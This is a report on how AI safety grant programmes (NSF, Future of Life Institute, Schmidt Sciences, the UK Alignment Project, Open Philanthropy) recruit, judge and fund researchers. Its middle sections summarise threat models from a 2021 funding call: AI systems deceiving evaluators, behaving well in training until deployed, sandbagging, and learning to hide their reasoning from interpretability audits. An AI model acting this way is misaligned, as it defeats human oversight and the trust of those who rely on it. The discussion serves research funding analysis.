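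One of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems and defences against them, the subject that NSF had excluded two years earlier. Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks or Ethan Perez, all former Open Philanthropy fellows, helped to write four of the 16 works cited in the workshop report, and all four are about attacks or defences. So some of the AI safety community's research had reached these academics by then. But the roughly 80 people listed came from universities, government and two companies, with none from AI safety organisations or Open Philanthropy.

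The participants wanted a larger research programme on AI safety, and argued that government should pay for it because companies find it hard to make money from safety. It isn't clear whether NSF has started one, or whether it has funded anything else jointly with Open Philanthropy. NSF does have experience of such partnerships. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* describes a wildfire research programme that NSF ran with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, and an office it created in 2024 to simplify joint funding.

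Outside this programme, NSF has also paid for research closer to Open Philanthropy's interests. It gave $9 million to Northeastern University, where David Bau works on interpretability, for a platform that lets American researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. That grant is nearly as large as the whole first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

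## Open calls by other funders

Three other open calls help show whether the NSF's name and reviewers or its rules brought in new people, which is hard to tell from the NSF programme alone.

- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in the AI safety community, held a grants competition in 2015. Elon Musk paid for most of it and Open Philanthropy for the rest.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced the first projects in its AI Safety Science programme in February 2025.
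- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners from other governments, charities and AI companies.

| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Schmidt Sciences, first round | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $6M planned, about $7M announced | $10M | £15M at launch, £27M by the awards |
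| Applications | about 300 | not published | over 800 |
| Awards | 37 | 27 | 60 |
| Success rate (arithmetic) | about 12% | unknown | about 7.5% |
| Average award (arithmetic) | about $190,000 | about $370,000 | about £450,000 |
| Reviewers | Outside experts, mostly professors | not published | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |

The averages assume that each funder spent the whole sum on the projects it announced.

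### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and leading researchers signed its open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. Its call for proposals opened on 22 January and the first deadline was 1 March, which gave people 38 days to apply (FLI, *Grants Timeline*, 2015). Nearly 300 people applied according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), or "over 300" according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

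Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the institute's grants as the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The institute's call drew about 300 applicants, a lot for such a new subject and more than Open Philanthropy's own PhD fellowship drew when it opened three years later. The total overstates how many academics wanted to work on catastrophic risk, because it includes people outside universities and the institute also invited proposals on unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons.

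The call did reach some well-established academics. Kumar names Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. Francesca Rossi, president of the field's main international conference organisation, also won a grant. Dietterich's project was about AI systems that encounter situations their designers never anticipated, and Veloso's was about systems that explain their decisions.

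Applying to the Future of Life Institute was easy. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) asked for a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV, much like the expression of interest that Open Philanthropy introduced ten years later. Applicants didn't need academic credentials, nor did they need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to encourage people to enter it.

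Insiders also applied. Someone shared the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI AI research grants*, hoping that its members would apply. Open Philanthropy later counted eight grants to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation, and to its summer programme. At least 10 of the 37 awards (27%) therefore went to applicants with insider ties.

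Their share of the money may have been larger. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the biggest award as $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for Nick Bostrom at Oxford to set up a centre on AI policy. Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the competition, was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. There is no sign that Dewey influenced the award, but the network was small enough for such connections to be common. For example, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that had submitted two proposals.

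Small budgets may have put off some outsiders. The organisers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. The staff suspected that this was partly because of the low budgets and long second application, which might also explain why the winners included little work on deep learning.

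The Future of Life Institute was also worried about academics who would relabel their existing research. It called this "fishing for money" in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) and promised not to fund it. But a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy's staff were more worried about relabelling than before. They didn't name any projects, so it isn't clear how common it was.

By then the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Some people involved in the competition also worked on later calls. Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who both won grants in 2015, worked on the 2021 call, and Dewey joined Open Philanthropy's staff.

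### Schmidt Sciences' two calls

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety, with an emphasis on methods for testing and evaluating AI systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, grantees could also get computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. Schmidt Sciences came from outside the AI safety community but relied on an organisation within it for some of this support.

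The known winners are established computer scientists. They include Huan Sun of Ohio State; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who is on OpenAI's board; and Daniel Kang and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, whose awards Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. These four are too few to generalize from, but none is an obvious outsider by academic field.

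In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals again under a new name, the Science of Trustworthy AI. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* relayed the call to its researchers and gave a deadline of 17 May. The awards could be much larger than before. Cummings (2026), writing for a grant-search site, reports one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more for large collaborations. A junior researcher could plausibly manage a project in the first tier but would struggle to assemble a team for the second. Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have announced any winners yet.

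### The Alignment Project

The British call drew far more applications. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

The short first application was therefore the main hurdle. About one applicant in eight got past it, and 59% of those won awards. In this first application, people had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, and another 500 for their timetable and results, and they could list up to five earlier pieces of relevant research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, though staff may have taken longer, since the awards came about three months later than planned.

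Unusually, each shortlisted applicant worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped to improve the proposal before a separate panel judged it. This gave applicants with no contacts in the field a substitute for the informal advice that insiders can get from friends. Staff had already rejected about 700 people, who did not get this help.

The winners came from only 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants from the other 34 countries may have sent weaker proposals, or there may have been only a few from each. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, also restricted the money it offered, up to $1 million, to research in Canada, and four Canadian researchers won grants.

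While staff were choosing projects, OpenAI joined the coalition with £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also joined, raising the fund from £15 million to £27 million. It's unclear whether the first round used all of this. In February 2026 the institute described £27 million as the total available, but *The Alignment Project*, published later by the UK AI Security Institute, says the first round awarded more than that.

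In February the institute also promised to open a second round that summer. By August it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. As with Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, researchers who missed the first round could not apply to a similar one the following year.

### Success rates and the size of grants

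Applicants had better odds in 2015 than in 2025, at 12% against 7.5%, mostly because the 2015 grants were smaller. At $1.35 to the pound, the Alignment Project could have used its £27 million to make about 190 awards of the average 2015 size, enough for nearly a quarter of its applicants. Adjusting for inflation would lower that figure somewhat, but the Alignment Project still had more money per applicant and gave larger grants to a smaller share of them.

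Award size matters for outsiders because a funder can fund a larger share of applicants by making small awards, but then lose the professors who can't hire anyone with them. The 2015 organisers seem to have done this. The Alignment Project's grants were large enough to fund research jobs. ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, says its grant will support five researchers full time for two years.

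### How the funders described the problem

The Future of Life Institute's call had the broadest wording. Applicants could propose almost anything that made AI more robust or beneficial rather than just more capable, and the examples ranged from proofs about software to the ethics of self-driving cars. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was at the time, but work on a near-term problem could also qualify for priority if solving it was a likely first step toward such work.

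In its first round, Schmidt Sciences wrote about the "safety properties" of AI systems, which is ordinary language for an engineer. Its 2026 call is closer to the AI safety community's concerns. Schmidt Sciences uses the word "misalignment" there, and the first of the call's three aims is to explain why advanced models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar situations.

The Alignment Project had the narrowest problem of the three. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. But the institute welcomed researchers from any discipline that could help, and told applicants that the work would need people who "may have never considered this topic before". NSF, by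 contrast, had accepted many kinds of safety problem but insisted on a particular kind of evidence.

### Academic review and its limits

The 2015 competition was the closest of the three to ordinary academic review. Outside experts, mostly professors, reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked the finalists. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety field.

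Even so, one panel member made a large difference. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that these proposals would not have advanced without him. If so, about a tenth of the awards depended on one well-connected reader. Professors on the same panel then approved all four, so he may have noticed good work that others had missed.

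The Alignment Project combined expert review with a good deal of freedom for the people paying. Each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria, and those funders included OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the systems in question. It isn't public how often their scores changed a decision. (The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes a different approach and uses temporary evaluators.)

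The project's advisers also overlapped with its applicants. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was on the advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant. The board's job was to guide strategy, and there is no evidence that Bengio had a say in this award. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, an organisation firmly within the AI safety community. So the British government brought in a new sponsor and many new applicants, but took advice partly from people the community already knew.

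### Whether outside funders reached different people

The Alignment Project funded some people whose backgrounds would be unusual on Open Philanthropy's lists. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and will apply the same tools to AI systems. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced another award to two economists, Smolin and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, will study a way to make the results of AI training more predictable.

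Together with Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026), these announcements name 14 researchers, all of them outsiders by employer and four of them economists. The recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call were mostly computer scientists and included no economists. But the 14 aren't a random sample, because universities tend to announce their professors' grants and the UK AI Security Institute picked Bergemann, Morris and Silverstein's projects to show the range of its portfolio. The institute has published the full list of 60 projects, so someone could get a much better answer by applying the three tests to all of them.

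Even if the difference is real, the sponsor may not have caused it. In 2021, Open Philanthropy accepted only projects on deep learning, which left economists with little to propose. The Alignment Project named economics among the fields it funded and offered up to £1 million per project. It also opened almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when scholars in every department had a reason to think about AI.

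The 2015 competition suggests that a call's scope affects who wins more than its sponsor does. The Future of Life Institute belonged to the AI safety community, but it funded an economist, a specialist in legal liability, and a team of philosophers and psychologists because it had asked for work on such subjects. Schmidt Sciences came from outside the community and asked for technical research on AI models, and the winners whose names are easy to find were computer scientists.

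A government or a well-known foundation may still attract applicants who would ignore other funders, though these lists can't show whether it does. An economist, for example, might ignore an invitation from an effective altruist organisation but answer one from the British government. To measure this effect, two funders would have to publish the same call at about the same time and compare who applied.

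### Professors who won more than once

Several people have won money both from Open Philanthropy and from one of the newer programmes.

| Researcher | From Open Philanthropy | From another funder |
|---|---|---|
| Surya Ganguli, Stanford | 2021 call | Alignment Project |
| Daniel Kang, Illinois | 2021 call | Schmidt Sciences, first round |
| Maksym Andriushchenko, ELLIS Institute | PhD fellowship, 2022 | Alignment Project |
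| Huan Sun, Ohio State | Two grants in 2025 | Schmidt Sciences |

Of the 18 named researchers, 14 from the Alignment Project and four from Schmidt Sciences, four (22%) also had support from Open Philanthropy. That share is probably a little high, because Sun came to notice through her Open Philanthropy grants. Without her, it is 3 of 17 (18%). Most of the named winners have no known Open Philanthropy grant, but the overlap is much larger than one would expect if funders picked at random from the world's computer scientists.

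Open calls can give established safety researchers an advantage even when funders welcome newcomers and don't favour their friends. The Alignment Project asked applicants for their most relevant earlier work, which a researcher who has already had a safety grant is likely to have. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute told applicants they didn't need any such work. As a field grows, reviewers can expect more of a track record, which makes it harder for people without one to compete.

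These funders draw their advisers from the same small group. Schmidt Sciences had already funded Kolter and supported Bengio's safety research when it joined the Alignment Project as a partner. Both men then became advisers to the project. An applicant rejected by one of these funders may find some of the same people involved at another.

For a funder that wants the field to grow, though, repeat winners are partly good news. Seven of the 24 recipients of the 2021 call had a visible connection to safety afterwards. Ganguli and Kang were not among them, but their newer awards raise the number to nine. Both have kept at least one project in the field, with money that Open Philanthropy didn't have to provide.

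## Vocabulary and views on AI risk as a barrier

Someone who has heard of a call and has a suitable project still has to describe the project in a way the funder's staff will accept. The call's wording can make this hard if applicants need to know terms such as "scalable oversight", understand how the funder thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, or agree that this is likely.

A researcher can meet one of these demands and fail another. A careful sceptic might understand the threat perfectly and put its probability at one in ten thousand. An engineer who has never read anything about alignment might worry a great deal about the threat.

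### What AI researchers know and what they believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, which terms they knew and what they thought of AI risk.

| Term | Meaning | Academics who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 30% |
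| Scalable oversight | Controlling and evaluating systems as they become more capable than people | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent systems to seek the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 80% |

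Academics don't know every term in their own field either. In the same survey, 44% hardly knew "Markov random fields", a standard topic in machine learning courses.

Many respondents nevertheless accepted the ideas. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The second claim is roughly what "instrumental convergence" means, a term that 63% hardly knew. If the same people answered the questions about the claim and the term, at least 14% accepted the claim but hardly knew the term.

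People can be concerned without thinking a catastrophe is likely. In the survey, 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have been concerned and also thought the risks were overstated.

Field suspects, on weak evidence, that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had only a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, and people who already worry about the risks have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short passage to read, in some cases by Stuart Russell. A page of background in a call for proposals could still teach newcomers the vocabulary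 and explain the threat, but it probably wouldn't change many minds.

### Part (c) of the 2021 form

In its 2021 call for alignment projects, Open Philanthropy required applicants to describe their project in three parts: (a) the planned steps, (b) the hoped-for result, and (c) how that result would help to avoid the failures described in the call, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems would deprive humanity of most or all of its influence over the future. Staff advised applicants to spend most of the proposal on (a) and (b), which left perhaps one page of the five-page maximum for (c). But the answers to (c) had to make sense, and staff warned that "we will examine them critically".

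The call described four failures:

- **Inadequate human feedback:** people can't judge the system's behaviour well enough to give it the right rewards.
- **Deceiving human evaluators:** a system with bad goals understands its trainers well enough to do things that look good to them and aren't.
- **Competent misgeneralization:** a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.
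- **Deceptive misgeneralization:** a system with bad goals behaves well throughout training so that people will deploy it, and then pursues those goals.

Applicants needed very little vocabulary for part (c), because the call explained these terms, but they did need to understand the threat. Formally, they didn't have to agree about the risk, since they had to explain how their work would reduce it but didn't have to estimate its size. Beckstead and Bergal warned that their account of the risks might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole. They wanted researchers who would "understand" those views.

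A professor who found the scenario absurd would still have had to choose between writing something she didn't believe and saying honestly that her result would help if such systems ever came to exist. It isn't clear whether staff thought less of a conditional answer.

### One project, described twice

Suppose a machine learning professor wants to study neurons that respond to several unrelated things. She might describe the project like this:

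> Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. We will train models in which fewer neurons are active at once, and test whether each neuron then responds to fewer concepts while the model stays as accurate. If so, developers will find the causes of errors more easily, and doctors and judges will have better reasons to trust a model's output.

This would be a perfectly good summary for most computer science reviewers. But the last sentence doesn't answer part (c), because a doctor's misplaced trust has little to do with an AI system that seeks power. She could replace it with this:

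> A system could behave well throughout its training and pursue a different goal once people rely on it. Tests may not reveal this, because a system that recognises a test has a reason to pass it. Auditors could instead examine the system's internal computations, but they may misread a neuron that responds to deception and also to poetry and waterfalls. Our method should reduce this mixing, and we will measure how much remains. We will work with small models, so the method may fail on larger ones. We would use it to check models but not train them to pass the check, because that could teach them to hide what they are doing.

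The new version describes the same experiment without special terms, so an applicant could answer part (c) well without the community's vocabulary. She did need to know several things about the threat, some of which were easier to find than others.

Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted the call's guide to this subject, *Interpretability*, by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. He distinguishes problems that developers can anticipate and test for from those nobody thought of, and hopes that auditors could catch the latter by reading a network much as programmers read code. He explains that neurons that respond to several unrelated things make this harder. If a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", an auditor can see the bias. But if the first neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the second to cars and waterfalls, the auditor can't be sure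 what the connection between them means. Olah treats bias as a stand-in for a much wider class of safety problems, so a professor who worked on fairness would have found a familiar starting point.

The point about hiding is harder to find. It appears in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a forum post by alignment researcher Paul Christiano from about ten weeks before the deadline. He argues that interpretability would at least give people a clearer warning before a system did something destructive. But if developers train a model not to appear to think certain thoughts, he expects training to produce a model that hides them.

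| What the professor needed to know | Where she could learn it |
|---|---|
| A system might behave well in training so that people deploy it | The call's list of failures |
| Tests miss problems that nobody anticipated | Olah's guide |
| Mixed neurons make an audit unreliable | Olah's guide |
| Training a model to pass an audit may teach it to hide | Christiano's post |

An applicant could write an adequate answer using the call and its guide. But the caveat most likely to impress a critical reader was in a post that regular forum readers would see but a professor elsewhere might never find.

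Newcomers also had to work out how much to read. LessWrong lists Olah's guide as a 14-minute read, but in its footnotes Open Philanthropy suggested several long reports, a series of blog posts and two books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. Reading these could easily take weeks, and the staff didn't say which of them an applicant could skip. Olah also recommended notebooks of computer code for reproducing earlier results. A reader, Evan Murphy, commented that they had taken him longer than expected to find, and explained where the links were.

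Olah wanted methods that could discover unexpected computations in a network without assuming in advance what it contains. At the time, many language researchers used probes, small models trained to detect a chosen feature, such as part of speech, inside a larger model. A professor who relied on probes might therefore have had to change her method as well as her argument.

### The draft on the Alignment Forum

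Before the call opened, Open Philanthropy asked readers of the Alignment Forum to comment on the draft. Staff were unlikely to add or remove research directions but were willing to change anything else. They particularly wanted feedback on the directions and on how they had presented their views on alignment. They wanted this writing to be "accurate and easy to understand" and to show readers how the research would reduce the risk from power-seeking systems.

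The public replies were mostly about other things. One commenter asked whether there would be a later call for work not specific to deep learning. Staff replied that the call was an experiment and that they might consider this in future. Another asked when feedback was due and whether this was the call a colleague had mentioned in his newsletter. A third had realised that an idea of his might fit under interpretability or truthful AI, and had written a page and a half that morning trying to connect it to the funder's concerns.

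None of the forum commenters asked whether an outsider could follow the text, though someone may have asked this in the draft documents, where readers could also comment. Forum readers were well placed to check accuracy but were poor judges of clarity, since they already understood the material. Staff may also have shown the draft privately to professors with no ties to the community, who would have judged its clarity much better.

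Open Philanthropy kept the draft's wording of part (c) in the published call, but staff added an introductory report by Richard Ngo to the suggested reading. They also listed the two kinds of deception as separate failures, whereas the draft had placed them under the other two failures. The final text attracted even less discussion. On LessWrong, the main document, posted by abergal, drew no comments, while Olah's guide drew 13.

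The man with the page and a half is only one case, but his experience suggests how much fluency helps. He needed a morning to connect his idea to the funder's concerns, whereas the hypothetical professor would first have had to find out what they were.

### How later calls handled it

By the time of its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy's staff had taken over most of this work from applicants by explaining why each research area mattered. An applicant with a suitable project could mostly point to the right area. The professor in the invented example could have named the area on finding features inside a model. Staff welcomed newcomers and would ask them to connect a proposal to the funder's motivations, if at all, only after the first application.

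They also explained much of the vocabulary as they went. For example, they defined "sandbag" as acting less capable in tests of dangerous abilities. But they used "scheming" twice in the list of areas without defining it there, even though anyone proposing a new way to align superintelligent systems had to explain clearly how it would avoid or reduce scheming.

The 2025 text was also easier for a sceptic to accept. Open Philanthropy called the kind of misalignment it feared "speculative" and its reasons for expecting it "plausible (but not conclusive)". An applicant could agree with that and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

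Open Philanthropy was most candid about the value of knowing its outlook in its call for AI governance proposals, which was taking applications by October 2024. It told applicants that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its AI grants would "likely improve" their odds. It also expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with its staff, who disagreed with one another on many points. The call invited research that might contradict the funder's views, such as examining the evidence for an important claim about the risks or arguing that a current policy proposal was unworkable or unwise.

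But the criteria may have favoured people who already wrote the way the staff did. At the first stage, Open Philanthropy looked mainly at three things:

- the theory of change, meaning how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe
- the applicant's track record
- strategic judgment, which included "reasoning transparency" (showing how sure one is and why) and being "scope sensitive" (giving bigger problems proportionately more weight).

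A political scientist may reason this way without having heard either phrase. If staff rejected her, she probably wouldn't learn whether the problem was her idea or her wording, because they didn't plan to give feedback on most first applications. In the 2025 technical call, staff could at least ask her to revise and resubmit.

Funders have some reason to demand more familiarity with AI risk from governance applicants than from technical ones. A reviewer can judge whether a technique makes neurons easier to read without deciding how dangerous AI is, but the value of a treaty proposal depends heavily on which dangers one expects. Still, the funder's language could puzzle even its usual readers. When Open Philanthropy announced the governance call on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the two comments on the post suggested defining "RFP", and the other was an automatic summary.

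### Academics and the word "mechanistic"

No academic seems to have published an account of struggling with the funder's outlook when applying to these calls, or of deciding not to apply because of it. The closest accounts come from interpretability, where academics have written about a very similar problem.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the insides of language models separately. Academics who worked on language began publishing on the subject in about 2016. Several years later a second group arrived from outside that field, often because they feared that language models posed an existential risk. The newcomers called their work "mechanistic interpretability", a term Olah had coined for research on image models. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared it on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, so many academics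 didn't know it existed.

The newer group also overlooked academic work. When it began publishing at academic conferences, professors complained that it was reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov objected in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of earlier work, and Yoav Artzi said another finding was probably not new. Both received grants through the 2021 call, so researchers who didn't share the community's reading and publishing habits could still get its money. Belinkov's name had been added to the list of recipients by 2025, despite his public criticism of those habits.

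Many academics have since adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe say this is partly because charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability and young researchers were eager to work on it. They found that the word could mean a causal explanation of how a network works, any study of a network's internals, any interpretability research at all, or work by people from the newer community. They belong to the academic side of this dispute, though they credit the other side with making the subject popular. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, also describes the dispute but reports that academics have not broadly adopted the term. If even some have adopted it for the money, a reviewer can learn very little about the research from seeing the word in a proposal.

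### Testing relevance or rewarding fluency

A funder with a particular aim has to ask whether a project serves it. The NSF's reviewers didn't ask about catastrophe, and most of the known projects were about physical machines, although the NSF's other rules contributed to that. Part (c) also gives reviewers an argument they can check. Some of what looks like fluency is real understanding. In the invented example, the second version showed reviewers that the professor had thought about how her method could backfire, which is useful to know about the research.

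But understanding the threat doesn't mean an applicant has a good project. A regular forum reader could write a persuasive part (c) for a mediocre project, while a stranger with a better one wrote about doctors and judges. Part (c) is also a poor defence against academics who relabel their existing research, because those best at relabelling will find it easiest to answer. It may catch only those who admit to having another reason for the work.

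Some academics object more broadly to how AI safety is defined. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that tying it to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may make people who doubt the risk resist safety measures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly criticises a tendency to restrict the field to catastrophes from future systems. These objections are reasonable when applied to a definition of the whole field, but they have less force against a single funder, which can pay for research on one danger without denying that others are also safety problems.

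The worry about fluency is more serious, but the funder could address much of it with little effort. Staff can make the connection to the threat themselves, as they largely did in 2025, or raise it in a conversation where the applicant can ask what they mean. Most of the 2021 recipients had no known ties to the community before the call, so they managed part (c) without any known help from it, though nobody outside the funder knows how many other applicants failed on that part.

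### Evidence that would settle it

An experiment could show which explanation is right. A funder could take past proposals, remove the names, and write four versions of part (c) for each, leaving the research plan unchanged. Each reviewer would then score one version of each proposal.

| Version of part (c) | Score if reviewers judge relevance | Score if reviewers reward fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument in the community's terms | High | High |
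| Sound argument in plain words | High | Low |
| Weak argument in the community's terms | Low | High |
| Weak argument in plain words | Low | Low |

The result would depend on how reviewers scored a sound argument in plain words compared with a weak one in the AI safety community's terms. The quality of the argument and its vocabulary would probably both affect the scores, which would show how much each mattered.

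Reviewers might pass this test and still be using a bad criterion, if a sound part (c) doesn't predict useful research. To check whether it does, the funder would have to score part (c) separately, fund a few projects with low scores on it, and ask people who hadn't seen the proposals to judge the finished work.

Neither study would count the people who read the call but didn't apply because they thought it was meant for somebody else. To study them, a researcher could show half of a sample of machine learning academics the 2021 text and the other half the 2025 text, then ask whether they would apply. Field found most of his respondents by emailing people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the same method would work here. Nobody appears to have run any of these studies, though Open Philanthropy's successor presumably still has the 2021 proposals.

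## References, prior contact and the people who read applications

At Coefficient Giving, the most important person for an applicant to convince is the investigator, because applicants usually take no part when senior colleagues discuss the grant. A stranger's chances therefore depend on how well the investigator understands the project and how much those colleagues trust the investigator's judgment.

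### From the form to the decision

In its AI governance request for proposals, Open Philanthropy advised people to spend no more than an hour on the expression of interest and expected a full proposal to take another two to six hours. Staff introduced applicants to an investigator only if both succeeded, and the investigator then helped to revise the proposal and settle the budget.

Investigations have become more demanding for applicants. Open Philanthropy estimated on an older version of its process page that an investigation would take an applicant 2 to 10 hours, usually starting with a one-hour call. Coefficient Giving now estimates about 20 hours. Investigators ask what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how she would use a larger or smaller grant.

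According to *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), a post adapted from the funder's internal guidance, staff then write up the case, including the best argument that the grant will achieve nothing and the investigator's reasons for rejecting it. They also ask whom they are betting on. Many of their favourite grants gave unrestricted money to someone already excellent at something the field needed. A funder that thinks this way will care at least as much about the person as about the plan.

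The funder will also try to keep the number of decision-makers small. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* explains a "50/40/10 rule" that the funder had adopted by 2017. If a programme officer recommended $20 million of grants, senior staff had to understand and support at least $10 million. For up to $8 million more, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could recommend the last $2 million with little more than basic checks. It isn't clear whether the rule still applies, though certain senior staff still have small pools of money they can use without the standard approval.

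This system can help a stranger if she first convinces an investigator. The investigator can then win approval for her project even if nobody else on the staff fully understands it, whereas a committee might have turned it down.

### Where a known name helps

The middle column of the table lists practices the funder has made public, though they come from different years and calls. The right-hand column is inference.

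| Point in the process | Published practice | How a known name may help |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Open Philanthropy advised past grantees to contact their last investigator before using the governance form | They can drop weak ideas before writing anything |
| First application | Governance staff looked at track record from the start | The reader already knows the record, so the applicant can spend her words on the idea |
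| Full proposal | Named advisers could help a governance applicant with no research record | An adviser whom staff trust in effect vouches for the newcomer |
| Outside advice | Staff could show governance applications to outside advisers | The adviser may know the applicant or her supervisor |
| Investigation | An organisation that staff knew well could get through in a week or less | Staff have less to check |
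| Renewal | A second investigation can be faster and simpler than the first | One grant makes the next easier to win |

Talking to an investigator before applying probably helps the most. A past grantee could ask one what to propose, while a newcomer had to get through two written stages before speaking to one.

An applicant can have a good record without being known to the funder, however. Open Philanthropy generally preferred governance researchers to work with an established institution, such as a think tank or an academic lab, and a professor whom nobody on the staff had met could easily satisfy that. Judging applicants by their record most disadvantages those whose record is hard to assess, such as a junior researcher with few papers or a scholar from a distant field.

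Formal references seem to play only a small part. The PhD fellowship required letters of recommendation, but Coefficient Giving doesn't mention referees in describing its process, and Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have asked for references in its 2021, governance or 2025 technical calls. Informal references may matter more. Levine writes that when staff could think of another funder that would logically support a project, they tried to ask that funder's opinion. An applicant with an earlier grant from the Long-Term Future Fund has somebody there who can speak for her. An NSF grantee has a programme officer who could do the same, but staff may be less likely to know whom to call.

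Being known can also count against an applicant. In its May 2026 post about the shortage of grantmakers, Coefficient Giving listed private information about grantees among its advantages. When a commenter asked why some organisations still needed money, the post's author replied that staff sometimes knew specific things that made them less keen. Staff have no private information, good or bad, about a stranger, and a cautious investigator may treat that as a risk.

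Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that investigators often have close ties to the funders and grantees in their field. It therefore requires investigators to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others who might create a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the case.

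These rules are sensible protection against favouring a friend, but they do much less about the smaller advantage an applicant gains from having met an investigator at a few workshops. Taking someone off a case also can't help an applicant whom nobody on the staff has heard of.

### Methods the evaluators don't know

The research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call leaned towards subjects the evaluators knew, and Open Philanthropy didn't present them as objectively the most important. This bias is reasonable because someone who knows a subject can tell a hard problem from a routine one, but it puts applicants with unfamiliar methods at a disadvantage.

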